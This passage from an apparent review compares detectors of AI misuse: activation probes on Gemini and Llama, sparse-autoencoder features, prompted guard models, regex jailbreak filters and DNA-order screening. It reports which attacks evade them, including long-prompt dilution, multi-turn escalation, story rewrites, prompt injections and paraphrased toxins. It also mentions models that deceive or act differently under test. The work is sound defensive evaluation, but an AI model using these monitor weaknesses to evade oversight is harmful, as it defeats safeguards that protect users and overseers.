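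Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its mean token score is above 0. A harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. On its own, the request has a mean score of 4, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean drops to almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

Attention pooling delays this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the probe has learned to give each token of the request 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 99% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the probe still favours the right tokens, but there are so many others that the request gets only 14% of the weight and the score falls to about −0.3.

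The team also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It worked well, but training was 22 times as expensive, largely because the activations for such long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore looked for pooling methods that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Their first design, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token in place of an average:

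score = Σ max (v_h · y_j), with the maximum over tokens j and the sum over heads h

Here y_j is the activation vector of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each head h has its own learned direction v_h. In the example, the maximum is 4 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt has more chances to produce one misleading token. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

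The team chose a compromise design for further tests. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average as the score. Text outside that window can't dilute the score, and a single odd token usually has less influence because it is averaged with nine others.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax.

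The main tests compared these probes with older designs and with Gemini models prompted to detect cyberattacks. The weighted error in the table combines these tests with others on short prompts and harmless security questions. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team rewrites missed | Weighted error |
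|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
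| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The new pooling largely solved the problem of length. The selected probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, fewer than either language model missed, while an ordinary attention probe missed 88%. The team had trained neither probe on long prompts.

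Multi-turn attacks, which start with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious later, were harder to detect. The selected probe missed about a quarter of them, roughly twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. The moving-average probe, which Anthropic researchers had proposed earlier, missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the selected probe.

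For the red-team test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42% of these rewrites but only 2% of attacks that used known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive, but the final version gave the attacking model only one attempt and no feedback. In an earlier version, the model had up to ten attempts and feedback on whether each had worked, but this succeeded no more often than repeating the first attempt. The result may reflect that model's ability more than what a skilled person could do, and the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

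The best probes that Kramár and colleagues tested seem to have come close to the language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. They also write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models they tested, but their results don't support this. That probe, a variant of the selected one, had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro.

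On ordinary short coding prompts, the selected probe had a false-positive rate of 0.7%, or 7,000 false alarms per million prompts. Combining the probe with a language model in a two-threshold cascade can reduce such errors. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When the team paired the selected probe with Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is clear, but the improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

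Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. They do not report how often the deployed probes catch attacks or raise false alarms. Their published tests cover only what users send to the model, and they leave probes on the model's outputs for future work.

### Sparse-autoencoder features and added questions

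In the two-number example, each number had a clear meaning. Real activations are rarely so tidy, because a single number may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate these meanings. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual loss:

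L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises differences between x and its reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises the use of many or large features. A probe can then use the features as its input. A person may be able to tell what the probe responds to from the features with the largest weights. To make this easier, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its probe with an extra penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

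Tillman and Mossing trained a sparse autoencoder with about half a million features on GPT-4o. For each passage, they took the highest value each feature reached on any token, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression. On most of their tasks, the resulting probe did better than one trained on the raw activations. For harassment, as few as ten features were competitive when training data was plentiful. But when they trained on English and tested on other languages, the feature-based probes generalised worse than ordinary probes. They also note that other researchers found little or no benefit from such features.

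Probes worked more reliably when Tillman and Mossing added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the activations at the last token. These probes needed fewer labelled examples than any other kind and generalised relatively well. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports a similar benefit for detecting malicious prompts from collections that the probe had never seen. Most of the improvement in ranking came from simply asking the model to classify, even with a criterion that had no real content. Naming the actual criterion mainly helped at low false-positive rates. The drawbacks are that the monitored model has to process extra text and that it receives a question about monitoring, which was the basis of Tillman and Mossing's worry about collusion.

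### When a language model is the better classifier

Josh Engels, a co-author of the Gemini paper, thinks people who need to classify something should usually use a language model instead of a probe. His team's results are consistent with this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error of any single detector and did much better than the selected probe on multi-turn attacks and red-team rewrites. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that asking GPT-4o was a strong baseline. They probably underestimated its performance, because they put little effort into the instructions and did not let the model reason before answering.

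Engels makes an exception for cost, provided that the probe uses activations the model has already computed. Most of the saving disappears if a developer has to run a second model just to obtain activations. The Gemini cascade suggests that this exception may cover the most important use for a company that screens every prompt.

He also makes an exception for cases where nobody can trust the model's own account, such as when it is being deceptive or behaves differently because it recognises a test. The argument for probes is strongest in these cases, but the evidence is hard to collect because researchers need examples in which they know the model was deceiving someone. The Gemini results don't test this use, because they come from prompts that experts could label by reading them.

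Another exception is when a model has the relevant knowledge but no one can find a prompt that brings it out. Labelled examples can then show the probe which distinction the developer wants. Tillman and Mossing's results are consistent with this, since probes with enough training data beat the prompted model on each of their tasks. However, they did not compare probes with a model fine-tuned on the same labels. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods, so a developer with many labels may do as well with an ordinary trained classifier.

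Engels's last exception is about confidence. A model may have information about how likely a claim is to be true but express it poorly when asked, and a probe can sometimes recover a better-calibrated estimate. This could partly explain the SimpleQA results. Better calibration would also help in a cascade, where a poorly calibrated score sends the wrong cases to the detector that uses more compute.

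## Do detectors recognise dangers they were not built on?

Labelling examples to train a detector is only worthwhile if the detector also catches dangers that were not among them. Published scores for trained classifiers and probes are often excellent, but many come from a weak test of this. Researchers commonly train on part of one collection of prompts and test on the rest, so the new prompts in the test come from the same sources as the training prompts.

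For example, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed a more flexible kind of probe on 86,800 prompts from a collection called WildGuardMix and tested it on 1,700 others from the same collection. On some models and some categories of harmful prompt, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe. The test compares the two designs fairly, but the more flexible probe may have learned regularities of WildGuardMix as well as harm.

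Such regularities can be trivial. Suppose a developer takes destructive agent actions from accident reports and harmless ones from the logs of routine sessions, and only the reports contain timestamps. A detector that looks for timestamps would get a perfect score on a random split and be useless on a live agent. *Prompted to Discriminate* cites earlier work in which probes scored above 98% on familiar data after learning trigger words. Even a change in length can make a detector fail, as with the standard Gemini probes described earlier, which were trained on short prompts and did badly on long ones.

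A better test uses sources that contributed nothing to training. Several groups have run one, with mixed results.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

The most favourable evidence comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text indicates that significant harm might follow. This category is broader than misuse, since it includes a patient's question about a dangerous dose even though nobody intends harm.

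All the training data was synthetic. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same topic and the same kind of people. It then wrote messages that someone might send in each situation, in four languages and a range of lengths, tones and styles. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the team trained a word-counting classifier and discarded the messages it could label from words like "minor" or "trivial". About 8,000 messages remained.

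The probes read activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The team tested them on six outside collections: requests to a chatbot, records of tool use, medical transcripts, conversations between doctors and patients, mental health discussions, and attacks in several languages. People wrote all of these except the tool-use records, which were synthetic. The team used parts of four collections during development, for instance to choose between probe designs, so only the mental health discussions and the multilingual attacks were completely unseen.

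The selected probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six. Probes on two smaller models scored 0.887 and 0.913. A classifier that used only word statistics did much worse with the same training data, so the probes were using more than vocabulary. The team also tried language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters as monitors, some prompted and some fine-tuned. These did about as well as the probes but needed about a million times as much computation.

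The largest language models did better than the probe. The paper gives the mean AUROC of a prompted Llama 3.3 70B as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

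The probes beat every language model except Llama 3.3 70B on the unseen multilingual attacks, but they did worse than nearly all of the models on the unseen mental health discussions, and the researchers do not know why.

The test was also easier than real use because it left out unclear cases, which a live monitor has to judge. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test cases, and the team dropped any that it rated as middling or could not label confidently. Using the same labeller for both may also have raised the scores of probes that reproduced GPT-4o's judgements of what counts as high stakes. But those judgements seem reasonable, since McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in a summary of the work that people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

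Adding 32 labelled real cases from the collection under test raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 cases raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models, which were not fine-tuned on the same cases. Much of the original error therefore came from the mismatch between synthetic and real text. A developer can often fix this with labelled examples from the setting where the detector will be used, but nobody has those for a danger they did not anticipate.

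The study is good evidence that a probe trained on a concept can recognise it in text from unfamiliar sources. It is weaker evidence that a probe can recognise unfamiliar dangers, because the synthetic training data already covered medicine, security, finance and some forty other topics.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026) reports a much less favourable result in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin combined 18 public datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information such as a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to divert a model from its task. An injection is indirect if the attacker hides it in something the model reads, such as an email.

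Fomin merged two of the datasets because they were similar, which left 17. Six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. Any feature that identifies one of those eleven datasets also reveals the label of its prompts.

The main detector was a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin first tested it in the usual way, by splitting all the prompts into five parts and training on four at a time. Then Fomin trained it on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC of probes on four models under both tests:

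| Probed model | Prompts split at random | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random harmless prompt outranks a random malicious one rises from about 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. The random-split scores also don't predict which probes will lose 8 points and which 16.

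Detection rates differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the unseen prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of an agent's tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

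Fomin could compare accuracy on six datasets with and without training data from the same source. Accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points lower without that data. Four of the six datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so the drop also occurs where the source doesn't reveal the label.

Some of the drop in AUROC may come from the way Fomin calculated it. The held-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Pooling counts such mismatches as ranking errors. But ranking was also poor within some individual datasets. The AUROC for BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, was 0.655, compared with 0.994 for the easiest mixed dataset.

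### Shortcuts tied to particular datasets

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. Fomin then removed each dataset in turn, retrained, and compared the weight of every feature j before and after:

r_j = min over datasets i of (weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets)

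Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the classifier trains on every dataset, but only 0.06 when one dataset is left out. Its retention r_j is then at most 0.03, so nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 were on Gemma (44%). The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts would have looked like good indicators of harm if judged only by how much more often they appeared in malicious prompts.

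The activations also contain a lot of information about which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier picked the right dataset out of 18 96.6% of the time from the sparse features and 89.1% of the time from raw activations, compared with a baseline of 5.6%.

Deleting the shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features contain the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance.

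Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, none of which closed the gap:

- Zeroing the shortcut features on Gemma improved held-out performance by 0.7 points.
- Adversarial training, which penalises the detector for using information that identifies the dataset, improved it by 0.4 points, but the results were unstable.
- Balancing the classes made no difference.
- Three ways of giving some datasets or attack types more weight made it worse by 0.5 to 1.0 points.
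- Removing the 16 directions that best identify the datasets made it worse by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, so the directions contain information about harm as well as about the source. A dataset of emails with hidden instructions is distinctive partly because of those instructions, so a developer can't delete everything that identifies the source without also losing information about harm.

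The remedies Fomin tried did not include adding a question after the prompt. Doing so improved ranking on unseen collections in *Prompted to Discriminate*, although that paper does not claim to remove the gap.

### Comparison with guard models, by type of attack

A probe that does worse on unseen data may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a judge (Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe). For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-positive rate. The probe never trained on the dataset under test.

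| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Injections in tool output caught | Extraction attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not testable | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not testable | 15.2% |
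| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| Prompted judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

Llama Guard 3 was far better on plain harmful requests and the probe was better on everything else, largely because of what Meta built Llama Guard to cover. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections when the probe caught 20.5%, so the table doesn't support Fomin's claim that probes lead all three detectors on indirect and agentic attacks at matched false-positive rates. Neither guard model accepts descriptions of an agent's tools, so Fomin could not test them on injections in tool output. The probe's high score on those injections is also less reliable than it looks, because they all come from InjecAgent, the dataset on which the smallest Qwen probe caught nothing.

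The comparison has biases in both directions. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 partly on public collections of attacks, which may include some of these datasets. Fomin matched the false-positive rates using the test's own harmless datasets, which a developer couldn't do before deployment.

The prompted judge is a weak example of a policy-reading classifier because it is a small model and its results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four versions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The best usable version, which had three examples in its instructions, caught 46.0% with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% at about the same false-positive rate.

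Trained text classifiers also performed poorly on these datasets. Of two that specialise in prompt injection, one caught only 8% of indirect injections, and the other caught nearly all of them but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Distribution shift can affect explicit rules too. CARE, the command guard described earlier, raised far more false alarms on outside collections than in its main test.

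### Class averages and fitted boundaries

Part of the problem may be how a probe learns its direction. Logistic regression uses whatever best separates the training prompts, including regularities that hold only in those prompts. A direction drawn from the average harmless case to the average harmful one is a cruder summary of the data, so it is less able to fit those regularities.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared two probes on nine models and seven safety benchmarks, holding out each benchmark in turn. Both probes calculate one score at every layer of the model and combine the scores with logistic regression. One bases each layer's score on class averages, and the other uses a fitted boundary. The Geometry-Lite probe itself uses distances to class averages, distances to the nearest training examples, and fitted boundaries, and summarises how these change from layer to layer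 in 39 numbers.

Before comparing methods, Sim and Park had also picked out three benchmarks as especially hard (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF) because they contain messages from real users or labels from people. The last column averages the AUROC on those three when each was held out:

| Probe | All benchmarks in training | One benchmark held out | Hard benchmarks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
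| Best single layer, fitted boundary | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.792 |
| All layers, class averages | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.839 |
| All layers, fitted boundaries | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.822 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 |

Fitted boundaries clearly did better than class averages on familiar benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the score for fitted boundaries fell by 0.065 and the score for class averages by only 0.022, which left the two level. Class averages were ahead on the hard benchmarks, but almost all of that lead comes from ToxicChat, where they scored 0.877 and fitted boundaries scored 0.799. Fitted boundaries did better on BeaverTails.

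Class averages held up better on new prompts partly because they separated the training prompts less well to begin with. Sim and Park measured how far apart each method placed safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. In the tests that held out a hard benchmark, fitted boundaries had a separation of 2.80 on the training prompts and 0.85 on the new ones, while distance to class averages had 1.05 and 0.96. Class averages therefore led by 0.11 on the new prompts, a small gap compared with the 1.75 by which fitted boundaries led in training.

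Fomin's results also suggest that class averages are not a general solution. A detector that used distance to class averages correctly classified 76.0% of prompts from unseen datasets, compared with 81.8% for the fitted probe. The difference was largest for indirect injections. On one dataset of email attacks, class averages caught 34.0% and the fitted probe caught 71.4%. An instruction hidden in an otherwise ordinary email may change the activations too little to bring them closer to the average attack. Sim and Park's benchmarks do not include attacks of this kind.

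Using class averages restricts what a probe can learn, and so does training it on only some directions in a model's activations. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found directions that separate harmful personas from harmless ones and trained probes only on those. Across ten test datasets, these probes generalised better than probes trained on the full activations.

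### Weapons-related training data

Testing on synthetic data can also lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how a team at Anthropic looked for the best way to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues had a similar aim with their blocklist of technical terms. The Anthropic team compared several kinds of detector:

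- name matching, which measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of dangerous items
- fastText, trained on single words and two-word phrases
- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples in the same way as the Constitutional Classifiers
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written policy
- a comparison of two language models, one of them specialised in weapons text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts its words much better than the ordinary one

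The team had no labelled documents, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless ones, and a version of the model without safety training answered questions about weapons to produce the harmful ones. The prompted Sonnet did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. The team did not score name matching this way because that method was only meant to catch part of the harmful material.

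Running Sonnet on the entire training corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the fine-tuned model. They also tried adding Sonnet as a second step and, separately, adding name matching to flag documents in parallel. They then trained language models from scratch on the filtered data and tested them on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science.

With the fine-tuned filter alone, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The team found no significant drop on ordinary benchmarks at that setting.

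Adding name matching did not consistently improve results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model was already catching most of the harmful documents that contained the names. O'Brien and colleagues found that a blocklist worked nearly as well alone as with a classifier. The two results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues tested name matching only as an addition.

Adding Sonnet removed the benefit of the fine-tuned filter. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, though the difference may be noise.

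Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, which were all a model's answers to questions. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to convey in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The team's scoring method could also have contributed. Harmful documents are rare in a real corpus, so a slightly higher false-positive rate can matter more there than two points of F1 on a synthetic test.

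The experiment shows that the best detector on synthetic documents may not be the best on real ones. The team discovered this only because it trained new models on the filtered data. The result is not strong evidence against policy-reading classifiers in general, because the experiment used one older model with a simple prompt, and only as a second step.

### What would settle the question

Most of these tests change the source of the text but keep the same kind of danger. For example, when Fomin held out one set of harmful requests, another stayed in the training data. Anthropic's researchers tested the Constitutional Classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, but the danger in that test was still chemical weapons. Developers need to hold out a whole kind of danger from the training data to learn whether a detector would catch one that nobody listed.

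Fomin did this in a secondary experiment. The table gives the share of prompts that the Llama probe classified correctly:

| Type of prompt under test | One dataset held out | Whole type held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

A probe trained without either set of plain harmful requests missed more than half of them. The results for jailbreaks and injections look better, since holding out the whole type made little further difference. But several of Fomin's mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks, and those jailbreaks seem to have remained in the training data.

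In their study of model weights, Orgad and colleagues used a cleaner method to test transfer from one harm category to another. They had a language model mark every category that each training example belonged to, removed first-category examples that also belonged to the second, and checked the result by hand. They then removed any test example from the second category that also belonged to the first. Without these steps, a test on supposedly unseen hate speech could include threats of violence that the detector had already trained on.

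Developers should hold out harmless requests on the same topic as the dangerous ones. For example, a developer who tests a detector on unseen requests about biological weapons should also test it on harmless biology questions, and keep both out of the training data. Otherwise, the detector could succeed just by flagging an unfamiliar topic.

Developers also need to fix the threshold before the test. The best threshold for Fomin's probe varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. At the default of 0.5, the probe's F1 on BIPIA was 17 points lower than at the best threshold. Setting a threshold so that exactly 1% or 5% of the harmless test cases raise an alarm hides this problem, because it uses information a developer doesn't have in advance. A stricter test would set the threshold on harmless traffic collected beforehand, then report both the detection rate and the false-positive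 rate on the new hazard.

The same test could compare all the kinds of detector, as long as the people who write the rules and policies finish before they learn which hazard types are held out. Otherwise, a policy could name a held-out hazard and give a language model information that the trained detectors lack. If a probe or trained classifier kept most of its detection rate on several unseen hazard types, with few extra false alarms, that would be good evidence that it had learned a description of harm broader than its examples. The closest existing result, 44.6% for harmful requests in Fomin's experiment, falls well short of that.

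## Do detectors still work when a request is reworded?

A detector that misses unfamiliar dangers could still be useful if it caught familiar ones however people phrased them. To test this, researchers can reword harmful requests and compare detection rates before and after. A small drop is not always a good sign, because the rate can't fall far if the detector caught almost none of the original requests. A miss also counts against the detector only if the reworded request still asks for the same harmful thing, which researchers don't always check.

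### Phrase filters

Patterns depend on wording more directly than any other kind of detector. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter of eight regular expressions that match phrases from well-known jailbreaks. The filter returns a fixed refusal to any request that matches one.

The test began with 60 attack prompts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote five new versions of each, with instructions to keep the intent, change the wording and avoid the original's trigger words. Maiorano fixed these 300 variants before measuring anything, so nobody could adjust them to suit the result. The filter blocked 10% of the originals and 2% of the variants:

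| Type of prompt | Originals blocked | Reworded versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 | 5 of 100 |
| Attempts to extract the system prompt | 2 of 8 | 0 of 40 |
| Types the filter was not written for | 0 of 32 | 0 of 160 |
| All | 6 of 60 | 5 of 300 |

On the 28 prompts of the two types it was written for, the filter's detection rate fell from 21% to about 4%.

The filter's low success rate before paraphrasing is as important as the drop afterwards. The same patterns had stopped every jailbreak and every attempt to extract the system prompt in Maiorano's smaller set of 17 attacks. The filter's success rate therefore fell more when it was tested on a larger collection of attacks in their original wording than when those attacks were paraphrased. A developer who had tested only the smaller set would have thought the filter was complete.

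In an earlier version of Maiorano's test, two systems seemed to block 98% to 100% of the attacks, which made their defences look almost immune to rewording. Both systems had a limit of five requests per second, and they were rejecting requests for exceeding it, regardless of content. When Maiorano slowed the test down, the system with only usage limits blocked nothing, and the system with every defence blocked exactly as many prompts as the phrase filter alone. Maiorano still concludes that usage limits resist paraphrasing, but they blocked 0% of prompts both before and after rewording, which doesn't show resistance.

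These findings all depend on 11 blocked prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the original detection rate runs from 5% to 20%. The 300 variants are also less informative than 300 independent prompts, because each group of five comes from the same original prompt.

Maiorano checked only 15 of the variants to see whether they kept the attack's intent, and argues that the result would hold even if more than half had lost it. That seems too optimistic. If half of the 100 reworded jailbreaks had become harmless and the filter had rightly let those through, the comparison would be 4 of 20 against 5 of 50, a difference that chance could easily produce. A drop in detection is still believable, since a filter that looks for certain phrases will struggle with text written to avoid them, but the size of the drop is much less certain.

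*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) switched off the phrase filter to test how many attacks the model behind it would refuse by itself. It therefore doesn't measure how rewording affects the filter, but it does show how using a pattern to count refusals can affect the result. The main test counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a set phrase. By that count, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none of the 45 prompts and none of their paraphrases. On a different set of variants, a language model acting as judge found that Gemini had refused between 56% and 100%, depending on the type of attack.

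The two figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different prompts and the judge was the same model it judged. Maiorano's explanation is that Gemini often refused in words the counter did not recognise. If that is right, the pattern for counting refusals failed for the same reason as the pattern for blocking attacks. The explanation also casts doubt on the first paper's claim that a live model added nothing to the filter's protection, because that paper used the same kind of counter.

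### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. Before filling an order, most run software that compares it with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. The software works as a blocklist with approximate matching, so it can recognise a listed sequence even after a few changes. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes.

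In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI design software could get harmful proteins past screening by rewriting their sequences while preserving their structure. The work is known as the Paraphrase Project because of this rewriting. The test set had about 76,000 digital variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants.

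According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (2025), two of the four tools did fairly well before any update, one had mixed results, and one let most variants through. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of variants.

The developers of three tools then updated their software. The best-known figure comes from the project's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. After the updates, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep the original protein's function. Ticong gives an average of 72% across all the variants, including those that probably would not work.

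The 23% and 97% figures aren't directly comparable. The 23% is for one tool, apparently the weakest, while the 97% is an average over several tools that leaves out the less plausible variants. The updates clearly helped, but these figures don't show by how much.

The gap between 72% and 97% is less worrying than it looks. Both before and after the updates, all four tools were more likely to flag variants whose predicted structure was closer to the original's. The variants they generally did not flag included a group that was unlikely to fold into a similar shape. If those proteins would not work, missing them does no harm, just as it does no harm for a chatbot filter to pass a paraphrase that has lost its dangerous meaning.

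But nobody made any of the proteins, so their function was only a prediction. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said laboratory work was an important check on such predictions, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins as safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures like the originals but did not necessarily stay active. The team concluded that design software can't yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both keeps working and escapes screening. The original results therefore probably overstate how many dangerous proteins the screening software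 would have missed. In the longer term, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects AI to improve faster at designing harmful things than at detecting them.

The 97% figure is also weak evidence of how well the software handles adaptive rewording, because the developers updated it in response to this project's variants. Redesigning proteins to evade the updated software would be a harder test.

Looser matching would also cause more false alarms. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told Michigan Public that the company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, so nearly every order it flags must come from a legitimate customer.

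In Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the project's leader, Eric Horvitz, says he wants screening to depend on "what the sequence does, not just how it looks". Designers of virus scanners made the same change when they replaced byte signatures with templates of behaviour. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening proteins by function is feasible, since physics and chemistry allow only a small share of possible sequences to do anything useful, and a model can learn those constraints. The paper proposes starting with toxins, which it considers the easiest case, and moving on to more complex functions.

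One existing tool works somewhat like a probe. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a check on what people enter into protein design software. It compares entries using a protein language model's internal representation, where proteins with similar functions should be close together even if their sequences differ.

### Harmful requests in other languages

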